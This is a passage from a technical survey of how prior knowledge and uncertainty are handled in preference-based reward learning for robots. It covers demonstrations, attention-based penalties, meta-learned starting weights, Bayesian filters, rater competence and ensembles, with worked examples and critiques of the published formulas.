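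In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues extended the method. They set ρ to 0.02 by default, whereas the corresponding factor for comparisons is 1. If a demonstration's summed features form a vector of length 50, the density at the unit vector w in that direction is e², or about 7, times the density at −w. Three such demonstrations raise the ratio to e⁶, or about 400, whether they are good or bad.

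The formula for p₀(w) in both papers leaves out a total that depends on w. The model of the demonstrator must divide by this total to make the probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to 1. Suppose the demonstrated run slips for 2 seconds and an average run for 10, and let w be the weight on slipping. The formula multiplies the prior by exp(2ρw), which favours rewarding the robot for slipping. With the total included, the factor is roughly exp(−8ρw) for small ρ, which correctly favours a penalty. Subtracting an average run's features from the demonstration's gives the same result.

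Palan and colleagues tested the prior in three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a target with the arm of a Fetch robot. A planner that knew the true weights supplied the demonstrations, and a simulated person answered questions that the program chose. The measure of success was the average cosine similarity between the true weights and weights drawn from the posterior. With one demonstration, ten questions gave as good a result as 30, 35 and 20 questions without one. (The paper describes runs of 25 questions, so the two larger figures must come from longer runs or from extrapolation.)

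More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for driving and landing. For the arm, three were worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues suggest that the arm's demonstrations were poorer, so adding more of them concentrated the prior in the wrong place.

The savings are probably smaller with a fixed log, because DemPref also uses its prior to choose the next question, and better questions may account for part of the gain. Bıyık and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations first. They argue that a demonstration is equally informative at any time, but that it makes the questions chosen after it more informative. With a fixed log there are no questions to choose, and the order of the data doesn't affect the posterior.

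Demonstrations bias the prior towards what people do, which can differ from what they want. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. In their study, 15 people trained a real Fetch arm, and many found it hard to steer with a keyboard. Rewards learned from five demonstrations alone sometimes put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. When the obstacle was closer to the robot than in training, the arm did not reach for its target. Participants preferred the robot that had learned from one demonstration and 15 questions.

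### Demonstrations in offline learning

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a single expert run to decide which steps of a segment matter. For each step t, their program finds the most similar state and action in the expert run and records the distance dₜ. The step's weight is

ωₜ = exp(−dₜ/h) / Σ exp(−dₜ′/h)

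where the sum runs over the segment's steps and h controls how sharply the weights differ. The segment's score in the Bradley-Terry formula becomes Σ ωₜ · rₜ instead of the plain sum of rewards.

This changes the likelihood and does not define a prior over scores. The weights sum to 1 within each segment, so a segment that matches the expert at every step gets uniform weights, and so does one that stays a constant distance away from the expert. Only the comparisons determine which of these two segments gets the higher score.

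The weights apply when a segment loses as well as when it wins. Suppose a segment has two steps, at distances of 0 and 2 from the expert run. With h = 0.7, the value that worked best, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. If the segment loses, training lowers the expert-like step's reward about 17 times as strongly as the other step's. Wins by other segments with similar steps have to offset this reduction.

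Gao and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs per task. They chose Meta-World partly because Shin and colleagues had found that policies can do well on a common offline benchmark even with wrong rewards. The table shows success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

| Use of the expert run | 100 comparisons | 200 comparisons |
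|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 42% |
| Pretraining the reward model | 30% | 31% |
| Adding artificial comparisons that the expert run wins | 47% | 45% |
| Weighting the steps | 62% | 69% |

Weighting has a large average advantage, although results on single tasks are noisy, with standard deviations often above 10 points. With 200 comparisons by real people, it reached 56 and 70 per cent on two tasks, compared with 19 and 39 per cent for a transformer reward model without the expert run.

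In the pretraining version, the reward model first learned to reward similarity to the expert and then trained on the comparisons. It did worse than a model that ignored the expert run in seven of the eight tasks, with either number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues think it overfitted to the expert's narrow range of behaviour. The result is a reason for caution about starting weights, but it doesn't test DemPref's prior, because the pretrained network had no distribution representing the uncertainty in its first guess.

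The artificial comparisons are closer to an explicit prior, since they act like fictitious games that the expert run wins. They helped slightly on average, but Gao and colleagues suspect that they conflicted with the real comparisons when there were 200 real ones. Weighting each artificial comparison less than a real one would be a simple way to weaken this prior.

### Unlabelled trajectories

A log without any judgements still records how one state leads to the next. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, use this to guess which steps influenced an annotator's choice. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a transformer as a world model, which predicts the next state from earlier states and actions. The transformer's attention weights control how much each earlier step contributes to the prediction. They assume that people judge a clip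 mainly by the steps that best predict how it continues. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, attention was high where the character lined up to jump from a platform.

Let ωₜ now be step t's share of the attention, and let G be the segment's current score, the sum of its predicted rewards. The method adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss, proportional to

λ · Σ (rₜ − ωₜ · G)²

The penalty pulls each reward towards the step's share of the total. If G is 10 and a step has 30 per cent of the attention, the target for its reward is 3.

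Like weight decay, this squared penalty acts as a normal prior, but over rewards instead of network weights. The penalty is zero whenever the rewards are proportional to attention, whether G is −50 or 50. The prior is therefore flat over the segment's score and informative only about how the score divides among the steps, whereas the Beta prior in UA-PbRL constrains the score but not its division. When Verma and Metcalf made λ so large that the comparisons hardly counted, the policy learned nothing, as expected from a prior that favours no segment over another.

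The penalty applies to every segment in a labelled pair, so its influence does not shrink as data accumulate. The same is true of weight decay on an averaged loss.

*Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022) uses an earlier form of the idea. Its penalty is the KL divergence between the attention shares ωₜ and the softmax of the rewards, exp rₜ / Σ exp rₜ′. The penalty is zero when each reward equals log ωₜ plus a constant, so a step with twice the attention of another should have a reward 0.69 (log 2) higher. Steps with more attention therefore get higher rewards even in a bad segment, whereas the 2024 penalty gives them the lowest rewards if the segment's score is negative.

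Verma and Metcalf tested their penalty on six Meta-World tasks and three simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. They generated the labels from the true reward, and the policy collected new trajectories as it trained. They compared their method with PEBBLE, the same learning algorithm without the penalty, and measured both relative to a policy trained on the true reward. Average relative success on the Meta-World tasks was 0.66 with the penalty and 0.56 without it. Average relative return on the control tasks was 0.59 with the penalty and 0.48 without it.

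Dividing the score equally among the steps did about as well as PEBBLE, so the gain depended on the attention weights. Another way of making the rewards reflect the environment's dynamics gave only part of the improvement.

The evidence for using this penalty offline is weaker. Gao and colleagues tried it on three tasks with 200 comparisons, using similarity to the expert run in place of attention. With the penalty, success rates were 37, 33 and 38 per cent, compared with 23, 27 and 44 per cent for a plain reward model. Putting the same weights directly into the Bradley-Terry score gave 75, 59 and 48 per cent. They suspect the added penalty conflicts with the preference loss.

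The penalty can also assign rewards of the wrong sign. Attention shares are never negative, so all the targets in a segment have the same sign as its score. Suppose a run earns a reward of 1 on each of three steps and −2 on the fourth, when it hits a shelf, for a score of 1. If the collision gets 70 per cent of the attention and the other steps get 10 per cent each, the target is 0.7 for the collision and 0.1 for every other step. Segments with a similar collision and a negative score give the collision a negative target, but a small dataset may contain few of them.

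Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that the states that are important for a world model's predictions may not be the ones that matter to a person. A scratch on a shelf hardly affects where the robot goes next, so the model would assign it little attention, even though an annotator may have rejected the clip because of it.

### Other tasks

A robot that has already learned to open windows and drawers has reward data that could help with doors. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use such data to find good starting weights for a reward network. They adapt a method called model-agnostic meta-learning. Let ψ be the starting weights, Dᵢ the comparisons for earlier task i, and L the usual preference loss. The program chooses ψ to minimise

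Σ L(ψ − a · ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

where the sum runs over the earlier tasks and a is the step size. The expression inside L is the network after one gradient step on task i. The program therefore looks for weights from which a single step leads to a good reward function for each task, even if the starting weights themselves suit none of them.

Hejna and Sadigh call the result a reward-function prior, but they don't state a distribution. The step size acts much like a variance. For a single free score that starts at r₀, one gradient step gives r₀ + a · g, where a is the step size and g is the slope of the log-likelihood at r₀. A normal prior with mean r₀ and variance v gives r₀ + v · g, with the slope taken at the new score. But the step size is the same for every weight in the network, while a stated prior could have a smaller variance for weights that hardly differed between the earlier tasks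 than for those that differed a lot.

They pretrained on ten Meta-World tasks and tested on six others, with artificial labels and five training runs per task. They used a twentieth of the largest number of comparisons in PEBBLE's own experiments. The method reached success rates near 100 per cent on almost all the tasks, while PEBBLE learned no useful policy from so few comparisons.

Whenever new answers arrived, the program reset the network to ψ and adapted it again to all the answers so far. A version that started from ψ but trained in the ordinary way did worse, though usually still better than PEBBLE. Starting weights therefore seem to help more if the program keeps returning to them, which is closer to how a prior works. In offline learning, all the comparisons are available at once, so the program would need to adapt the network only once.

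The bias comes from how the earlier tasks were solved. In one test with real people, a robot arm had to close a door, which it could do by simply slamming into it, but the pretrained reward encouraged it to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh cite this as a case where pretraining restricted the reward too much. They expect training from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

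### Other people

People can also disagree about what they want from the same task. Variational preference learning represents each person by a latent vector z, which an encoder infers from their comparisons. The prior p(z) is the distribution over z before the model sees any of a person's comparisons. Since each z gives a reward function, p(z) induces a prior over reward functions.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced the method. In their control experiments, they learned the mean and standard deviation of p(z) along with the networks, which they say improved performance and made training more stable. The training objective depends on these two quantities only through the KL penalty. If the encoder's output for person i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the average penalty is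 smallest, in each dimension of z, at

μ = the average of μᵢ
σ² = the average of σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ)²

Learning the prior is therefore a form of empirical Bayes across people. The prior is wide if people differ or if their comparisons leave z uncertain.

Policy training is offline. For each logged trajectory, the program draws a z from p(z), labels the steps with the rewards for that z, and stores the z. It then trains one policy that takes z as an input. For a new person, the encoder estimates z from a few comparisons, and the policy acts on that estimate. p(z) therefore determines which reward functions the policy is trained on.

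A normal prior fits badly if annotators fall into separate groups. Suppose z has one dimension and half of the annotators have an encoded mean of −2 and the other half 2, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best normal prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.06. About 37 per cent of its samples lie between −1 and 1, where there are hardly any annotators. The policy would do much of its training on rewards that match almost no annotator's preferences. A mixture of two normal distributions would avoid this.

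The likelihood also leaves the scale of the rewards uncertain. Poddar and colleagues found that the scale varied widely with z, which made it harder to train one policy on the rewards for all values of z. They replaced the reward of a state with the average probability that a given person would prefer it to other states in the log. This average is close to a win probability φ for a single state, and like φ it lies between 0 and 1.

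In one experiment, simulated people wanted an agent to reach one of two places in a maze. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model averaged their rewards, and its policy went to the wrong place. The latent-variable policy reached each person's goal about as reliably as a policy given the goal. Training used 5,000 sets of comparisons, each from one simulated person, which is far more than most offline projects can collect. The paper also reports success on a household task with 100 simulated people.

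The best-known results, on language models, are not evidence that the prior helps. With a GPT-2 reward model and two types of user, the method predicted 75 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent for a single shared reward. But Poddar and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to zero in these experiments, so the prior p(z) had no influence on the reward model, and the improvement came from the encoder. The posterior collapse that Kim and Kim later found in this method would also make the prior useless.

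A prior over people reflects the preferences of the earlier annotators. If they all cared mainly about speed, p(z) assigns little probability to someone who minds scratched shelves. The reward model may not even have a value of z that represents such a person, in which case more comparisons from that person would not correct the error.

### Pretrained reward models

A general reward model, trained on many robots and tasks, can score a log before any local annotator has seen it. To build one such model, *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) took a vision-language model with about four billion parameters and trained it on more than a million recordings of robots and people. Robometer takes a video and a written instruction and predicts how far the task has progressed in each frame. It also learns to pick the better of two videos.

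A program built these pairs without hand labelling. It matched successful runs with failed ones, videos of the right task with videos of another, and forward clips with clips that run partly backwards.

This specialised training matters. Liang and colleagues tested how well several models ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, using new recordings from three institutions. They scored each ranking against the true order with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Robometer scored 0.64. GPT-5 mini, a general model, scored 0.19 when asked to estimate progress from shuffled frames. Ranking attempts by a vision-language model's probability that the task was complete scored 0.13. General models used in these ways would be poor starting guesses for a reward.

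Liang and colleagues tested Robometer's rewards offline on two tasks, using a mix of expert and noisy demonstrations from a robot arm that was absent from Robometer's training data. They labelled the steps with the pretrained rewards, unchanged and without any local comparisons, then trained policies by implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm. Over 20 trials per policy, the average success rate was 2.4 times that of the best alternative.

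They tested local correction separately, on a dataset of about 11,000 successful and failed robot runs. The table shows how well the models ranked these runs.

| Model | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Robometer, unchanged | 0.44 |
| Robometer, all weights fine-tuned | 0.80 |
| General vision-language model, all weights fine-tuned | 0.10 |

The pretrained reward model was a much better starting point than the general one. However, 11,000 runs are far more data than a few hundred comparisons, and fine-tuning again provides only starting weights. Liang and colleagues give no distribution over rewards to show how strongly local evidence should override the model.

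Pretraining also builds in a definition of success. In Robometer's training data, progress in an expert run rises evenly with time, so a robot halfway through a recording is counted as halfway to its goal even if it has been waiting. Robometer measures task completion, which is only part of what annotators care about. A corridor run and a wet-floor run that both end at the dock could get the same final progress, even though the robot slipped most of the way on the wet floor. Other reward models make cruder errors. RoboReward, an earlier vision-language model, often gave the maximum reward when a robot picked up the wrong object.

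An engineer could turn a pretrained model's output into a stated prior with two extra numbers. Let s(τ) be the model's final progress estimate for a run and s̄ its average over the log. The centre of the prior can be

r₀(τ) = b · [s(τ) − s̄]

with φ₀ = 1/(1 + exp(−r₀)) as the corresponding win probability. The prior is then Beta(nφ₀, n(1 − φ₀)), where n is the number of fictitious games. For a run with s = 0.9 in a log with an average of 0.6, setting b = 4 gives a prior score of 1.2 and φ₀ = 0.77. With n = 10, the prior is Beta(7.7, 2.3).

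The engineer can choose the values of b and n that best predict held-out comparisons. Estimating two numbers from several hundred comparisons involves little double counting. If the pretrained model ranks the local runs no better than chance, b should be near zero, and every run gets the same symmetric prior.

This check measures only the model's average reliability. If one comparison in 20 involves a wet-floor run, a model that ranks the other runs well but misses slipping will still get a large b, and its prior will overrate the wet-floor runs. Fitting a separate b for them would reveal the problem, but only about ten of 200 comparisons would involve these runs.

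## How do Bayesian reward models carry a prior through to uncertainty?

The width of a prior is useful only if it still affects the reward model's uncertainty as comparisons come in. A Bayesian reward model preserves this effect by computing a posterior over rewards. The reliability of the result depends on where the engineer placed the prior and how the model approximates the posterior.

### Where to place the prior

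A Bayesian reward model can have a prior over the trajectories' scores, the weights of the reward network or the reward function itself. The choice matters most for trajectories that nobody compared, because the comparisons affect their scores only if the prior links them to the scores of compared trajectories.

If every trajectory has its own independent prior, comparisons between some trajectories don't inform the estimates for similar ones that haven't been compared. A wet-floor run with a Beta(1, 1) prior and no comparisons keeps a score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.81, even if annotators have judged a hundred similar runs. UA-PbRL uses its prior model to connect the trajectories.

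A prior on feature weights assumes that each feature has the same effect per unit everywhere, including outside the data. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the posterior for the reward per second on a wet floor has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. No logged run spent more than 10 seconds there. For a new run that spends 40 seconds there, the contribution to the reward has a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 2. The uncertainty grows with the distance from the data, but the model still assumes that the fortieth second lowers the reward as much as the first.

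A Gaussian process puts the prior directly on the reward function, using a formula called a kernel, k(x, x′), that gives the prior covariance between the rewards of any two steps x and x′. The covariance between two trajectories' scores is the sum of k over all pairs of steps, one from each trajectory. Suppose every score has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and after the comparisons, the score of one corridor run has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A new run whose score has a prior correlation of 0.95 with the corridor run's score then gets a mean of 1.43 and a standard deviation of 0.42. With a correlation of 0.1, the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is still almost 1, because the model stays close to its prior for runs far from the data.

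The kernel therefore determines which runs count as similar. If it compares positions and speeds averaged over a run, a run that hits a shelf in its last second will look nearly identical to one that doesn't. *Conservative Value Priors* (Valdettaro, Li and Faisal, 2026), which uses Gaussian processes to estimate long-run values, points out that engineers usually design kernels by hand, which is hard for complex tasks. A neural network learns its own measure of similarity, but calculating a posterior over its many weights requires a lot of computation.

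### A prior on a few directions in weight space

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) keeps a posterior over only a few combinations of the reward model's weights, which takes less computation than a posterior over every weight. Its method, PreferenceEKF, normally chooses which logged segments a person should compare, but it can also update the posterior from comparisons it did not choose.

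The reward network has two hidden layers of 64 units. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose state consists of 17 numbers, that makes about 5,400 weights, and a full covariance matrix would have 29 million entries. PreferenceEKF uses 200 coordinates instead, so the matrix has 40,000. It constructs them as follows:

1. The program trains the network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps of stochastic gradient descent, using one comparison per step.
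2. It discards the first 20 sets of weights and keeps every second one after that, which leaves 200 snapshots.
3. A singular value decomposition finds 200 perpendicular directions that span the snapshots. These form the columns of a matrix A.
4. The last snapshot, θ*, becomes the origin.

From then on, the weights can only take the form θ = θ* + A·z. Each of the 200 coordinates of z has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 0.07.

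A mean of zero may suggest an uninformative prior, but the eight warm-up comparisons shape it in two ways. Let r*(τ) be the score that the warm-up network gives a trajectory, and let g(τ) be the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. For small z, the prior on the trajectory's score is approximately normal, with

mean r*(τ) and variance 0.07 · ‖Aᵀg(τ)‖²

The prior centres every score on the warm-up network's guess, including the scores of runs that nobody has compared. The warm-up also determines the directions in A, because each training step moves the weights along gradients of the eight comparisons. The prior variance is zero outside these directions, so no number of later answers can move the weights there. If none of the eight comparisons involved slipping, the model may be able to learn little about it from later answers.

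The later updates do not use the warm-up comparisons again, so PreferenceEKF avoids the double counting in UA-PbRL.

### One update per answer

An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the posterior after each answer. It treats z as the hidden position and the annotator's choice as the measurement. Let m and C be the current mean and covariance of z, and let p be the predicted probability that the annotator prefers τ₁ to τ₂. The filter first adds 0.0001 to each coordinate's variance. It then computes how sensitive the prediction is to z:

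h = p(1 − p) · Aᵀ[g(τ₁) − g(τ₂)]

With y = 1 if the annotator chose τ₁ and y = 0 otherwise, the update is

K = C·h / (hᵀC·h + 0.07)
m ← m + K·(y − p)
C ← C − K·hᵀC

The filter recomputes h around the new estimate and repeats the calculation, for a total of five passes. It can then discard the comparison, because m and C hold everything it will use.

The constant 0.07 is the assumed variance of the measurement noise. Zhou and Biyik describe it as an allowance for mistaken labels that prevents overconfident updates. But under the Bradley-Terry model a choice has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair. Setting it to 0.07 makes one answer about such a pair count as much as 3.6. (The paper also describes the measurement as two probabilities, one for each trajectory, which would double this figure.)

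For example, suppose the lead of one run over another has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the first run wins. The exact posterior peaks at 0.40 and has a variance of about 0.81. The filter gives a peak of 0.87 and a variance of 0.62. With a noise variance of 0.25, it would give 0.39 and 0.81, close to the exact values.

For lopsided pairs, the error goes the other way. If the prior mean of the lead is 4.6, the model predicts a win with 99 per cent probability. An unexpected loss should then reduce the lead by 0.97, but the filter reduces it by only 0.16 because p(1 − p) is close to zero. Zhou and Biyik present small updates to confident predictions as a natural property of the filter, but if the warm-up network is confidently wrong about a run, the filter needs many contrary answers to correct the error.

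The program obtains a reward function by drawing z from the posterior and computing the corresponding weights. It can generate as many reward functions as it needs without training another network.

### Predictions improved more than policies

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 datasets from D4RL, a collection of offline benchmarks, covering walking robots, mazes and a robot hand twirling a pen. Each method received the eight warm-up comparisons and 60 more, with artificial labels, roughly 5 to 15 per cent of which were wrong. They mainly measured the log-likelihood of held-out comparisons, averaged over learning and normalised.

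On this measure, PreferenceEKF beat an ensemble of five networks by 0.05, a Laplace approximation by 0.21 and dropout by 0.25. Its lead of 0.01 over Monte Carlo sampling of the network's last layer could easily be chance (p = 0.064), but PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, while the sampling took 13 hours.

PreferenceEKF scored only 0.01 higher with chosen questions than with random ones (p = 0.077), while the ensemble gained 0.12. PreferenceEKF's small gain is encouraging for offline work with a fixed set of comparisons.

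PreferenceEKF also had the lowest expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, it came second to the ensemble with chosen questions. The extent of this test is unclear because the figure's caption mentions one walking task and three training runs, while the appendix refers to all 12 tasks. Calibrated predictions are also limited evidence of calibrated rewards, since much of the uncertainty in a prediction is annotator noise. The test pairs came from the same logs as the training pairs, so the test shows little about states the logs don't cover.

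The advantage disappeared in policy training. Policies trained on the different methods' rewards reached similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. This may be partly because offline benchmarks are often insensitive to reward quality. Another reason is that the program labels each state with the average reward over all the sampled networks before training the policy. If the samples range from 0.9 to 1.1 for one state and from −3 to 5 for another, but both average 1, both states get the label 1. The prior's width still influences how far each answer moves the average, but policy training doesn't use the remaining uncertainty.

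In one of several other experiments that varied the prior, no method had warm-up data. PreferenceEKF used randomly chosen directions for A and still predicted better than the other methods, so its advantage doesn't depend on the warm-up. This test doesn't measure how much the warm-up prior helps, because the other methods lost their warm-up data too.

On one walking task, Zhou and Biyik kept the warm-up but compared directions taken from it with random ones. The warm-up directions worked well in small subspaces, but random directions caught up or did better as the number of dimensions grew. This fits the idea that the choice of directions matters more in a small subspace, because a large one will probably contain the right directions anyway. Warm-up snapshots from Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, worked poorly, perhaps because they varied too little.

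The prior variance needed tuning. Predictions improved over the first few answers and then steadily worsened when the variance was large and the assumed noise was low. They hardly improved when the variance was small and the assumed noise was high. No method predicted well on labels from many real annotators. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a single normal distribution cannot represent.

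### Allowing for the rater's competence

A narrow posterior can still be wrong if the annotator misunderstands the task. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) model this possibility in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*. Their method, posterior sampling for preference learning (PSPL), starts from an offline set of comparisons and later collects new ones.

As in DemPref, the true score of a trajectory is w · Φ(τ), a weighted sum of its features. The rater doesn't know w exactly and judges by an estimate w̃, drawn once from a normal distribution around w with a standard deviation of 1/k in each weight. The probability that the rater prefers τ₁ is

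1 / (1 + exp(−c · w̃ · [Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂)]))

Here k measures the rater's knowledge and c the consistency of the choices. A rater with c = 0 chooses at random, and one with a large c and a small k reliably makes the same mistakes.

PSPL starts with a normal prior on w and updates it with the offline comparisons. Agnihotri and colleagues call the result the informed prior. The logged transitions similarly give an informed prior on how the environment behaves. In each later episode, PSPL draws two pairs, each containing a reward function and a model of the environment. It finds the best policy for each pair and runs both policies, and the rater compares the runs. When only a fixed log is available, the informed prior is the final posterior.

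The rater's limited knowledge sets a minimum on the uncertainty. Suppose a weight w has a prior variance of 1 and the rater has k = 2. Unlimited comparisons would reveal w̃ exactly, but the variance of w would still be 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. An ordinary Bradley-Terry posterior would shrink to a point at w̃ and leave out the remaining error.

Agnihotri and colleagues also prove a bound on simple regret, the amount by which the final policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The rater's competence enters through γ, an upper bound on the probability that the rater picks the worse trajectory. For N offline comparisons and K later episodes, the regret bound is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to √(δ/K). The larger term of δ is

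exp(−N · (1 − γ)³ / 4)

Competence therefore determines how many offline comparisons it takes to shrink this term to a given size. With γ = 0.5, it takes eight times as many as with γ = 0.

The printed formula for γ seems to have a sign error. Let t be a limit that the errors in w̃ exceed with probability at most 1/N. This limit is proportional to 1/k. Let Δ be the smallest difference in true score within any offline pair and B a bound on the size of the summed features. The rater's errors can reduce the apparent lead of the better trajectory by up to B·t, so the proof's earlier steps imply

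γ = exp(−c · [Δ − B·t]) + 1/N

The paper prints Δ + B·t instead, which makes a less knowledgeable rater look more reliable. For example, with four features, N = 1,000, B = 1, Δ = 0.2 and c = 10, lowering k from 50 to 10 reduces γ from 0.061 to 0.003 under the printed formula. Under the corrected formula, the same change raises γ from 0.31 to above 1, where it is no longer a useful bound.

The regret bound is also too optimistic for a rater with imperfect knowledge, because the proof includes errors in the learned transitions but drops errors in the learned rewards. The bound falls to zero as K grows, whatever the value of k, even though such a rater can mislead the program forever.

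The experiments give better evidence of the role of competence. In RiverSwim, where an agent swims against a current, and MountainCar, where a weak car must climb a hill, regret fell as k, c or N increased. PSPL also beat two earlier methods, though one of them received no offline data. It still beat them when Agnihotri and colleagues gave it wrong values of k or c, but its regret rose with the size of the error.

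An engineer can estimate c from the data but not k, because a single rater provides only one draw of w̃. The model allows several raters, and differences between them would give some information about k, unless they share a misconception.

The exact posterior is hard to compute, so the practical version of PSPL approximates draws from it. For each draw, it keeps each offline comparison with probability 0.6 and each later one with probability 0.75, shifts the prior by a random amount, and finds the MAP estimate. If data are plentiful, keeping comparisons with probability q gives the draws a variance of (1 − q)/q times the posterior variance. That factor is 0.67 for q = 0.6 and 0.33 for q = 0.75, and it equals 1 only for q = 0.5. Agnihotri and colleagues chose 0.6 and 0.75 for performance, and at these values the spread of the draws understates the uncertainty.

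### Ensembles and dropout

Most engineers who want uncertainty from a reward network use simpler methods, such as ensembles. An ensemble is several networks trained on the same comparisons, with different random starting weights and often a different order of training data. The more their predictions differ, the higher the estimated uncertainty.

The implied prior is the distribution of reward functions that the random starting weights produce. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which is time on the loading ramp, and no logged run used the ramp. Training never changes that weight, so each network keeps its random starting value. The networks' disagreement about the ramp therefore equals the prior's spread, as it should. But the initialisation settings determine that spread, and engineers choose them to make training work, not to express beliefs about rewards.

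Disagreement is a poorer guide to uncertainty where data exist. Full training can remove it however few comparisons a run has, just as it can remove the error in random network distillation. If training stops early, the disagreement depends on the stopping time. For example, if two free scores for the same run start at −1 and 1 and follow gradient ascent on a single win against an opponent at 0, the gap between them is 1.36 at t = 1.69 and 0.04 at t = 100, in the units of training time used earlier, although the evidence is the same.

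Dropout needs only one network, and gives a measure of uncertainty if it stays active when the network predicts. If it switches off last-layer units with probability q and scales up the others to compensate, the variance of a score is

[q / (1 − q)] · Σ uⱼ²

where uⱼ is the contribution of unit j to the score. More comparisons reduce this variance only if they happen to make the contributions smaller or spread them over more units. For a score of 6.4 made up of 64 equal contributions, q = 0.3 gives a standard deviation of 0.52, no matter how many comparisons support the score.

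Shin and colleagues tested ensembles and dropout as ways to choose which logged segments a person should compare. Their ensembles normally had seven networks that differed only in their random seeds, and they applied dropout only to the last layer. They selected questions either by disagreement, which favours pairs on which the networks' votes are most evenly split, or by information gain, which estimates how much an answer would reveal about the reward function.

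How much the networks disagree can differ a lot from how much an answer would reveal. If half the networks score one run 0.01 higher than another and half score it 0.01 lower, the vote is split evenly and disagreement is at its maximum. But an answer would reveal almost nothing, because every network gives the two runs nearly the same score. If the differences are 3 and −3, the vote is still split evenly, but an answer would provide 0.72 bits of information, out of a possible 1.

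The table shows results on the five tasks where Shin and colleagues had found that the reward matters. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy.

| Task | Random questions | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
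| HalfCheetah, random data | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Traffic merging | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Robot kitchen | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement beat random questions on all five tasks, but their own figures show it losing on traffic merging. Dropout usually did worse than random questions. The numbers are averages over three training runs, so small differences mean little. In a pilot study with six people, ensemble disagreement was again the best of the methods and scored 123 on the medium maze, where the true reward gives 135. (These are raw scores and not percentages.)

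The ranking also depended on the offline algorithm used to train the policy, and with a different algorithm dropout did better than the ensemble. Policy returns are therefore an indirect test of uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik's measure skips policy training. By that measure, choosing questions by dropout's uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random, which supports the doubts about dropout. For the ensemble, information gain did better than disagreement.

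An ensemble needs some data before its disagreement is informative. In HalfCheetah, choosing questions by ensemble disagreement had the largest advantage over choosing them at random when the program started with 50 random comparisons. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 were too few to train networks with meaningful disagreements, and that after 100 the reward was already good enough. An engineer with two dozen comparisons should therefore be careful about penalising rewards based on ensemble disagreement.

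### Putting the caution in the values

A method can also leave the reward model unchanged and add caution during policy training. Valdettaro and colleagues place a prior on action values. The value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s and then following its policy π. A conservative prior has a low mean, which amounts to assuming that an action leads to poor results unless there is evidence otherwise in the logged data.

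The log doesn't contain values directly, but in a deterministic environment each logged step provides an equation. If action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′, then

r = Q(s, a) − γ·Q(s′, π(s′)) + noise

where γ is now the discount factor. The program combines these equations with the prior and chooses the actions with the highest posterior mean. Suppose the log shows that the corridor is worth 5 and contains nothing about the loading ramp. With a prior mean of 0, the ramp's value stays at 0 and the robot takes the corridor. With a prior mean of 10, it would take the ramp.

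Valdettaro and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions, a low enough prior mean and a large enough prior variance rank every action whose value the logged data determines above every action whose value it doesn't determine. The policy therefore needs no separate penalty for uncertainty. Their Gaussian-process version computes a standard deviation for each value but doesn't use it to choose actions.

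For larger tasks, they train a neural network with the usual loss plus a penalty κ·(Q − μ)² on actions that the current policy would take. Here μ is the prior mean, and κ is inversely proportional to the prior variance. On 15 D4RL datasets with the true rewards, this version had an average score of 76.9, compared with 68.9 for implicit Q-learning and 9.0 for the same algorithm without the prior. They tuned κ for each dataset by running policies in the real environment, which isn't possible in offline learning, so the comparison probably overstates the method's advantage.

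Combining a value prior with preferences is difficult because comparisons of equal-length segments do not determine the zero point of the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, lowering every reward by 0.1 lowers the value of an endless task by 10, so a prior mean of 0 that was conservative before the shift may be optimistic after it. As a general way to set the prior, Valdettaro and colleagues suggest subtracting the smallest reward in the log from every reward and then using a prior mean of 0. The result does not depend on the original zero point, but this can make the prior too pessimistic.

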